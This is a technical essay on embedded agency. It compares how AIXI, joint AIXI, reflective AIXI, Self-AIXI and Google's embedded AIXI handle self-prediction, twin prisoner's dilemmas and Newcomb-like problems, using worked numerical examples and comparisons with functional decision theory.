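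Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned about AIXI's size than its computability. AIXI has to be much bigger than any environment it learns about, but an embedded agent is smaller than its environment and can't hold even one complete description of it.

### Its own choices tell it nothing

In AIXI's formula, the actions are inputs to the program *q*. AIXI learns from what happens after it acts, because percepts rule programs out. But choosing an action never by itself changes the relative weights of the programs. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) treats its acts the same way.

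Even if AIXI were computable, its exclusion from the world it predicts would cause trouble when it faced a copy of itself. Suppose two copies play one round of a prisoner's dilemma in sealed rooms, and their past percepts leave weight only on programs in which an action in one room doesn't affect the other. Both copies then defect, as twins who follow CDT do.

Playing many rounds might help, because AIXI's prior also includes short programs in which the other player copies AIXI's move. After enough matching moves, AIXI might believe one of these programs and cooperate, although it would be wrong to think that its move causes the other player's. But if both copies have always defected, the hypothesis that the other player always defects fits the history just as well.

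Nate Soares has argued that AIXI could not learn to bargain with a mind reader who has access to its code. Running a certain program internally, where the mind reader could see it, might help AIXI, but in AIXI's model only its actions affect the environment. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, replies in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that such situations almost never occur, and that nobody could read AIXI's code because an uncomputable agent has none. The second reply applies only to AIXI itself, since any approximation that someone could run would have code.

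Paul Christiano has a different worry, that AIXI would discover physics and conclude that a computer produces its actions. It would then expect its choices to have no effect, and would base them on far-fetched hypotheses in which they did. Wyeth answers that AIXI gets its actions as free input, so a physical explanation of them can only make a program longer. Even if AIXI gave weight to such explanations, they would add the same amount to the value of every action and cancel out. This is a good reply, but treating actions as free input also prevents AIXI from learning that a computer produces them.

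### Nothing can change its policy

AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing the best action at every step until the end of its lifetime, and it gives no weight to the possibility that it is part of its environment. An approximation of AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own computer, which critics call the anvil problem.

The mistake is easier to see when the damage is less severe. Suppose a robot can take a corridor where a magnetic field will scramble its processor, or a detour that reduces its total reward by 2. Afterwards it will choose ten times between a button that gives a reward of 1 and a button that gives nothing, and it knows which is which. If it plans as AIXI does, it values the corridor at 10 and the detour at 8. But with a scrambled processor it would press buttons at random, for an expected reward of only 5.

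Wyeth argues that AIXI could learn to avoid this. If it sees its arm do something other than what it chose, it can learn that the environment affects how reliably its actuators carry out its choices. Its prior includes programs in which the corridor makes its button presses random, and under those programs the corridor is worth 5. Some programs also stop producing percepts at some point, which can represent death. So AIXI can represent the effects of damage, even though it models damage to its mind as a malfunctioning arm. However, it needs evidence from milder accidents first, and it may not survive being hit by an anvil. Wyeth suggests that pain is part of how humans evolved to deal with the same problem.

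### The four problems of embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a foil for embedded agents, whose difficulties they divide into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** How can an agent compare its options when it has no function from its actions to outcomes, only a world that contains it? AIXI avoids this question by treating its actions as free inputs.
- **Embedded world-models:** How can an agent learn about a world too big for it to describe? AIXI's lack of a grain of truth belongs here, and so does its inability to include itself in its model.
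- **Robust delegation:** How can an agent make sure that a more capable successor, or its own future self, will still pursue its goals? AIXI has no need to ask, since it assumes that its policy can't change.
- **Subsystem alignment:** How can an agent made of parts prevent those parts from working against it? AIXI treats itself as having no parts.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) address the first problem, though someone still has to supply the graph. FDT also helps a little with delegation, since FDT agents have less reason than CDT agents to rewrite themselves, but it doesn't show how they can trust a successor whose reasoning they can't follow.

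FDT's way of using observations also conflicts with the need for small world-models. To follow the plan that looked best before it saw any evidence, an agent must have foreseen every situation. But an embedded agent sometimes has to consider possibilities that had never occurred to it. Planning for every observation is also much harder than choosing a single act. With two acts and twenty possible observations, there are 2²⁰ policies, just over a million. Demski and Garrabrant find it strange to leave this larger task to the earlier, less capable self.

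### Causal and evidential agents that act repeatedly

The standard theories already let an agent's acts be evidence about the world, but philosophers mostly apply them to single choices. Everitt and colleagues extend them to agents that, like AIXI, alternate between actions and percepts. The agent's model assigns probabilities to both its percepts and its own actions, and both may depend on a hidden state. The model must give every action a nonzero probability so that the agent can condition on it.

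Each version of the theories has its own way of predicting the next percept eₜ from the history *h*:

- Action-evidential: P(eₜ | h, aₜ), which conditions on the next action.
- Policy-evidential: P(eₜ | h, πₜ…πₘ), which conditions on everything the agent's policy π prescribes from now until step *m*.
- Causal: P(eₜ | h, do(aₜ)), which intervenes on the next action.

A causal agent that intervenes on its whole policy makes the same prediction for the next percept as the third version, so there is only one sequential CDT. The predictions match because intervening on later actions gives the agent no evidence about the hidden state, and those actions can't affect an earlier percept.

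Everitt and colleagues show that the two evidential versions differ with an example in which a parasite attracts its hosts to cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It loses 4 if it sees a doctor, who can cure it, and 10 if it has the parasite and goes untreated. If it doesn't see the doctor, it always meets a kitten when healthy and meets one with probability 0.2 when infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. In the model, infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so both evidential agents would leave it alone.

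The action-evidential agent first considers skipping the doctor, which by itself is no evidence about the parasite. It has a 40% chance of being infected and meeting no kitten. If it does meet one, which has probability 60%, leaving it alone lowers its probability of infection to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the first agent goes. The policy-evidential agent also counts its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, which makes skipping the doctor worth about −3.5, so it stays at home.

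This result depends on how the model treats agents who meet no kitten. They still make a second choice, which has no consequences, and the model gives each option probability 0.5. The policy-evidential agent conditions on that choice too, which halves the weight of the infected agents who meet no kitten. If we removed that choice, the same formula would give skipping the doctor a value of about −5.1, and both evidential agents would go to the doctor.

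Everitt and colleagues also let an agent in Newcomb's problem pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, or look into the opaque box before choosing.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract offered before the prediction | Refuses, takes one box | Refuses, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Chance to look first | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't care, takes both |
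| Parasite | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

The policy-evidential agent considers its whole policy, but it isn't updateless, because it reconsiders after each percept. With a 99% accurate predictor, it values the policy "look, then take one box" at $990,000, but once it had seen a million dollars it would take both boxes. It can foresee this, so it rejects the policy and doesn't look.

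Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is adequate, partly because neither represents the logical connection between an agent and a copy of its code. They saw TDT and updateless decision theory as possible alternatives, but in 2015 neither had been explicitly formalised. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still described FDT as hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly, and used the action-evidential theory instead.

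### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to have it predict its actions along with its percepts. Researchers generally assumed this would fail, but hadn't proved it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

Joint AIXI treats its history as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. Each hypothesis νᵢ gives probabilities for the whole sequence and starts with weight wᵢ. After a history *h* and an action *a*, the hypothesis has weight

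wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

where ξ is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses, known as the universal distribution. (Wyeth and Hutter's printed formula omits the factor wᵢ.) Joint AIXI uses these weights to predict the next percept, and plans for the greatest expected reward.

Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its action, so it follows action-evidential decision theory. If it pets a kitten, it becomes more confident that it has the parasite, but AIXI would not.

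Joint AIXI can therefore learn from its choices, but it still lacks a grain of truth. It is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them exactly describes how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter couldn't find a useful guarantee about its actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions to make its predictions fail.

### Failing to learn an environment that copies the action

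One very simple test environment for joint AIXI has two actions, 0 and 1, and a percept that is a reward equal to the action. A person would notice the pattern after a few steps. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that for some infinite sequence of actions, the universal distribution never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action.

Wyeth and Hutter infer that the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. For example, if its probability for the correct percept repeatedly drops to 0.9, the product of its probabilities is below 0.00003 after 100 drops. AIXI avoids this because its prior contains the copying environment as a separate hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts every percept correctly whatever the actions are, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole series never falls below the hypothesis's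 initial weight.

The probabilities that joint AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalising means dividing each probability by the sum of them all. For example, if the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, normalising raises the first to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that after this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

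Together, the two results show where the missing probability goes in the copying environment. Normalising fixes the predictions, so the missing probability must be going to the possibility that the sequence stops, not to the wrong percept. Joint AIXI learns which reward would come next, but on the adversary's sequence the probability it assigns to there being no next reward does not converge to zero.

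### What remains unproved

Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would produce such a sequence of actions. The sequence can't be computable, because then one of joint AIXI's hypotheses would predict the whole history and joint AIXI would learn. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and joint AIXI could easily predict the result. So an agent that played well would avoid the problem, but Wyeth and Hutter haven't proved that joint AIXI plays well, in this environment or in reasonable environments generally.

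The positive result covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random ones, though this is an open question. The result also doesn't establish how quickly joint AIXI learns. To match what is known about AIXI, they would want to show that when joint AIXI picks its own actions, its predictions converge quickly in every environment in AIXI's class.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that might do better, which keeps joint AIXI's hypotheses but changes their weights only in response to percepts. For any series of percepts and actions, it gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI's or joint AIXI's mixture gives them. It therefore can't fail on the copying environment the way joint AIXI does. They say it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, while judging both by causal standards.

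## Versions of AIXI that model themselves

Joint AIXI has no correct hypothesis about itself, but other versions of AIXI avoid this defect. Reflective AIXI can predict other agents of its own kind. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, have beliefs about whole universes that contain them.

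### An oracle that may toss a coin

Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If each program can predict the other's choice, no pair of choices is stable. If the first would show heads, the second predicts this and shows tails, but the first predicts that and shows tails too.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. A reflective oracle answers whether the probability that a program M returns 1 is greater than *p*, where M may consult the same oracle. It must say yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

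The random answers deal with programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, such as this one:

```
def M():
    if oracle(M, 0.5) == "yes": return 0
    else: return 1
```

If the oracle always answers yes, M always returns 0, so yes is wrong. If it always answers no, M always returns 1, so no is wrong too. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, M returns 1 exactly half the time, the only case where a random answer is allowed. If M's query used 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that M returned 1 with probability 0.3.

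Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer consistently about all such programs at once. An agent can then use it to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

½ × (1 + u(1) − u(0))

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. Suppose act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The probability is 0.375, so the oracle says no and the agent takes act 0. The agent doesn't need a list of the other players, because they are just parts of the program that describes its world.

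When several of these agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the oracle's coin tosses make each agent show heads half the time. Each agent varies only its own act when it compares its options, so the agents follow causal decision theory (CDT) and both defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth

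Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares applied the same idea to AIXI. They enlarged its prior to include environments described by programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is such a program, so its prior includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs, which gives it the grain of truth that AIXI lacks.

Nobody has an oracle, but in 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles, unlike AIXI, are limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses can eventually settle on the oracle's answers. Wyeth and Hutter point out that one could therefore run an approximation of reflective AIXI for as long as one likes and then use its latest guess. However, there is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled.

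Cole Wyeth and colleagues took this further in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), constructing a class of policies that meets the conditions of a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. By that theorem, players in a repeated game who start with a grain of truth and respond optimally to their beliefs end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. They may play quite differently before then. For example, someone whose opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock will choose paper, though the equilibrium is to pick at random.

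Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. If the program above is changed to return 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no, whichever answer the oracle gives will be correct, so it can give either one. There are infinitely many programs like this, and an oracle's answers about them could spell out any infinite string of bits, including one that no program could produce.

This freedom also makes it important that all the agents consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other and must each choose a side of the road. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left or for both to keep right. There is a reflective oracle for each equilibrium, and if the drivers used different ones, they could crash. Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify.

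Reflective AIXI can predict its twin correctly, but it still treats its own actions as free inputs, so it defects for the same reason AIXI does.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It has beliefs about its environment, as AIXI does, and separate beliefs about which policy it is running. AIXI plans as if it will take the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts how it will behave after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest value given those predictions.

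Suppose an agent can stay outside a room and get a reward of 6, or enter and choose between a red button that gives 10 and a blue one that gives nothing (the numbers are invented). AIXI values entering at 10. If Self-AIXI predicts it would press the red button only half the time, it values entering at 5 and stays outside. If it has learned from experience that it picks the better option 90% of the time, it values entering at 9 and goes in.

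Self-AIXI can learn to plan more than one step ahead. Once it has learned that it improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, it includes that improvement in its predictions, and its next choice improves on them again. Catt et al. proved that it ends up acting like AIXI under certain conditions, one of which is that its prior over policies contains its own policy. They didn't show how to meet this condition, but Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since done so using reflective oracles.

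Another condition is roughly that trying an unusual action should not make the agent's later behaviour look much worse than usual. Catt and colleagues expected any reasonable prior to satisfy this, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that some simplicity priors do not. The agent can then remain stuck forever with a policy that is suboptimal by its own beliefs, like a Self-AIXI that never enters the room because it always expects to press the wrong button. Letting the number of steps the agent plans ahead grow without limit solves the problem, but planning any fixed number of steps ahead does not.

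Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, so when it sees itself cooperate, it learns about its own policy but not about its twin's.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. In their framework, a universe is a probability distribution over complete histories of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent gives each universe a prior weight and updates the weights after each action as well as each percept. It evaluates an action by conditioning on taking that action, so it follows the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues.

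Take a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to universes where both players cooperate, 0.4 to universes where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. If it cooperates, it concludes that the other player cooperates with probability 0.8. If it defects, that probability is 0.2. Its options are worth:

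- Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
- Defecting: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

So it cooperates. Self-AIXI would keep only the separate probabilities, which are 0.5 for each player. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

Joint AIXI also learns from its own actions, but it has no grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues supply one by including universes whose programs can consult an oracle. Some of their agents use a reflective oracle, and others use a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions, such as "Given this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than *p*?" The predictions come from a weighted mixture of programs that can consult the same oracle.

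When a program runs forever without producing an answer, a reflective oracle may treat it as if it had returned 0 or 1, which arbitrarily affects the agent's predictions. The new oracle excludes such programs, but it requires all the agents to share one prior. It also limits how often they can consult it, so they can only approximate the best plan, though the approximation can improve over time.

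Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting agents embedded AIXI. With either oracle, each agent considers universes that contain several such agents, so their predictions of themselves and of one another converge to the truth.

This result also requires a shared oracle, which in effect supplies a consistent set of mutual predictions in advance. A real system would have no such oracle and would probably lack an exact grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit would remain in that case.

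### Similarity as shared description length

The agent in the example cooperates because its own policy is evidence about the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity. Let λ be a universe, π the agent's policy in it, and ν the environment, which includes the other agents. If *w* is the agent's prior, the degree of similarity is

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

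This compares the weight of the universe with the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent. In the example, independence would give each of the four cases a probability of 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, universes where both players cooperate have a similarity of log(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.68 bits, and those where only one cooperates have −1.32 bits. The average over all four cases, weighted by probability, is 0.28 bits, which measures how much the agent can learn about the other player's policy from its own.

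If the agent uses a simplicity prior like AIXI's, the similarity is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the policy and the environment together. Suppose two agents run the same 1,000-bit program. Describing them separately takes 2,000 bits, but "run this program twice" might take only 1,010, so the similarity is about 990 bits, up to a constant.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior of this kind always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, whichever programming language one uses to measure simplicity. They do this by constructing a policy and an environment that share a long, complicated subroutine. Describing either one alone takes many bits, but describing both together takes only a few more.

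The theorem doesn't specify which other agents a given agent will regard as similar. But embedded AIXI bases its choice on its probabilities for the whole universe, not on the score. So, like an agent following functional decision theory (FDT), it defects against a program that runs its code and then does the opposite.

Similarity can also help the agent predict. Its total prediction error is at most the number of bits that its prior assigns to the true universe. This bound is higher by exactly S(λ) for an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment. In the example of the two identical programs, the bounds are about 1,010 bits for joint beliefs and 2,000 for separate ones, though the actual errors might differ much less. When errors are averaged over universes, weighted by the prior, an agent with joint beliefs never predicts worse than one with separate beliefs.

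### The twin prisoner's dilemma, worked through

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two copies of an agent that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma above. Each copy cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates to gain a reputation. They don't know at first that they are copies. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other player has the same policy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior.

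Let *q* be the agent's current probability that the other player is a copy, and let *c* be the probability that an independently drawn policy would cooperate in the next round. If the agent cooperates, a copy will cooperate too. If it defects, a copy will defect. Its options are worth:

- Cooperating: 2 × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *c*]
- Defecting: 1 + 2 × (1 − *q*) × *c*

Cooperating is better by 2*q* − 1, so the agent cooperates when *q* is above one half. In a single round against a proven copy, *q* is 1, and the agent compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

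If α is below one half, both copies start by defecting. But each round in which they do the same thing is evidence that they are copies. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. Two independent policies would both have done so with probability *m*², and two copies with probability *m*. By Bayes's rule,

q = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

Here is how this develops if α is 0.2, with invented values for *m*:

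| Rounds of mutual defection so far | *m* | Probability of a copy | Next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From then on both agents cooperate, and each further match makes them more confident that the other is a copy. If *m* never fell below 0.3, because the prior gave that much weight to policies that always defect against a defector, both agents would defect forever.

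The outcome therefore depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior should make α large, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. This is true of any particular pair of agents, but there are far more ways for two agents to differ than to be identical, and α depends on the total weight of each kind of universe. That total depends partly on how short the code for "run this twice" is in the chosen programming language.

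An agent that stands outside its environment, as AIXI does, can reach the same result if it wrongly believes that the other player copies its move. Meulemans and colleagues show that if this belief has a prior probability of α, the agent starts to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agent. The embedded agent needs only the true belief that the two moves are correlated.

### What the agents converge to

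Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would gain by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, which builds on Spohn's work on games. It has two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others.
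2. Those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

Both conditions hold if both players cooperate and each believes the other's choice will match its own. They also hold if both players defect and each believes the other would defect regardless. When the payoffs are known, the conditions cannot both hold if one player cooperates and the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and could guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting.

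Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games where the players know the payoffs and see one another's moves, embedded agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. A similar theorem covers more general environments, where the agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, but it guarantees much less because the second condition applies only to beliefs about actions the agents actually take. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never change, and never find out that it was wrong. In these environments, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

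The theorems therefore establish that the agents will come to predict correctly what happens, but not that they will do well.

### Comparison with functional decision theory

Embedded AIXI cooperates with a copy of itself, as an FDT agent does, but without having to suppose anything impossible. It is uncertain which policy it is running, and when it considers defecting, it gives more weight to universes whose agent would defect in the same situation. Meulemans and colleagues say this captures some of the core intuitions of FDT without relying on suppositions that nobody has yet defined.

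But the agent can do this only while it gives defection a positive probability. Its wide prior guarantees that it does, because the prior includes universes where the agent acts at random. After many rounds of cooperation, though, its beliefs about what would accompany a defection depend on very unlikely universes, and experience never tests those beliefs.

Suppose both copies switch to defecting in some of these universes, while in others an error makes only this agent defect. Defecting yields 1 in the first kind and 3 in the second, while cooperating yields almost exactly 2. If an error in one agent is more probable than a joint switch, defecting looks better. This is the cosmic ray problem again, and an FDT agent doesn't have it.

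Embedded AIXI also fails in XOR blackmail as evidential decision theory does, paying if it has learned the blackmailer's rule and then receives a letter. Planning ahead doesn't help, because the agent calculates the probability of a letter from the history so far and the action it has just taken, not from what its policy says to do with a letter. It therefore gives a policy of refusing no credit for the letters that policy would prevent. For the same reason, the agent takes both boxes if it can see that both are full, and it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

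The agent would refuse the blackmailer if it chose a whole policy by its prior beliefs, as an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) does. However, the convergence theorems concern beliefs the agent has already updated. An updateless agent would keep weighing possibilities by its original simplicity prior, which depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. It might continue to make sacrifices for the sake of predictors it had long since learned did not exist. Wyeth and Hutter regard UDT as a more extreme departure from AIXI and leave it out of their study.

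| | FDT | Embedded AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| How it knows what goes with its choice | From a graph given in advance | From its prior and experience |
| How it evaluates an option | Supposes that its function returns it | Conditions on doing it |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Cooperates if a copy is probable enough |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays |
| Two full transparent boxes | Takes one | Takes both |

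FDT assumes that someone has already drawn a graph of what depends on the agent's function. Embedded AIXI doesn't need this graph, and it can learn from matching behaviour that another player is probably a copy. But it learns only correlations, so it can't distinguish a predictor from a gene as FDT's graph does. In the parasite example of Everitt and colleagues, it would therefore leave the kitten alone. It also needs a shared oracle and unlimited computing power, neither of which is part of FDT's definition.

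Meulemans and colleagues go further and argue that an embedded agent should use evidential reasoning. They say that CDT suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's choice is part of the ordinary course of its universe, so treating the choice as an intervention discards evidence about what other agents will do.

This argument is not decisive. A causal theorist can use an intervention to compare options without believing that anything outside the universe is acting on it. She can also make the same predictions as an evidential theorist about what will happen, and disagree only about which hypothetical should guide her choice. The Google group also had a practical reason for its preference. The models behind current AI systems estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

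### Agents made of the world's own material

Even embedded AIXI computes its plan with a procedure that nothing in the universe can damage. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this protection in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only bits in the memory of the machine that runs the environment, and the environment can overwrite them. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

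The agent in Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, so the agent doesn't need an exact description of a world larger than itself.

In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, without taking any agent's point of view. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would have changed the world's physical state. This offers a formal answer to MacAskill's question about which algorithm a physical process runs, and the agent can use it to locate its own program in the world. The agent's utility depends on which programs run and what they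 return. In the original theory, however, running an additional program can never make things worse, so the agent cannot regard any experience as worse than none.
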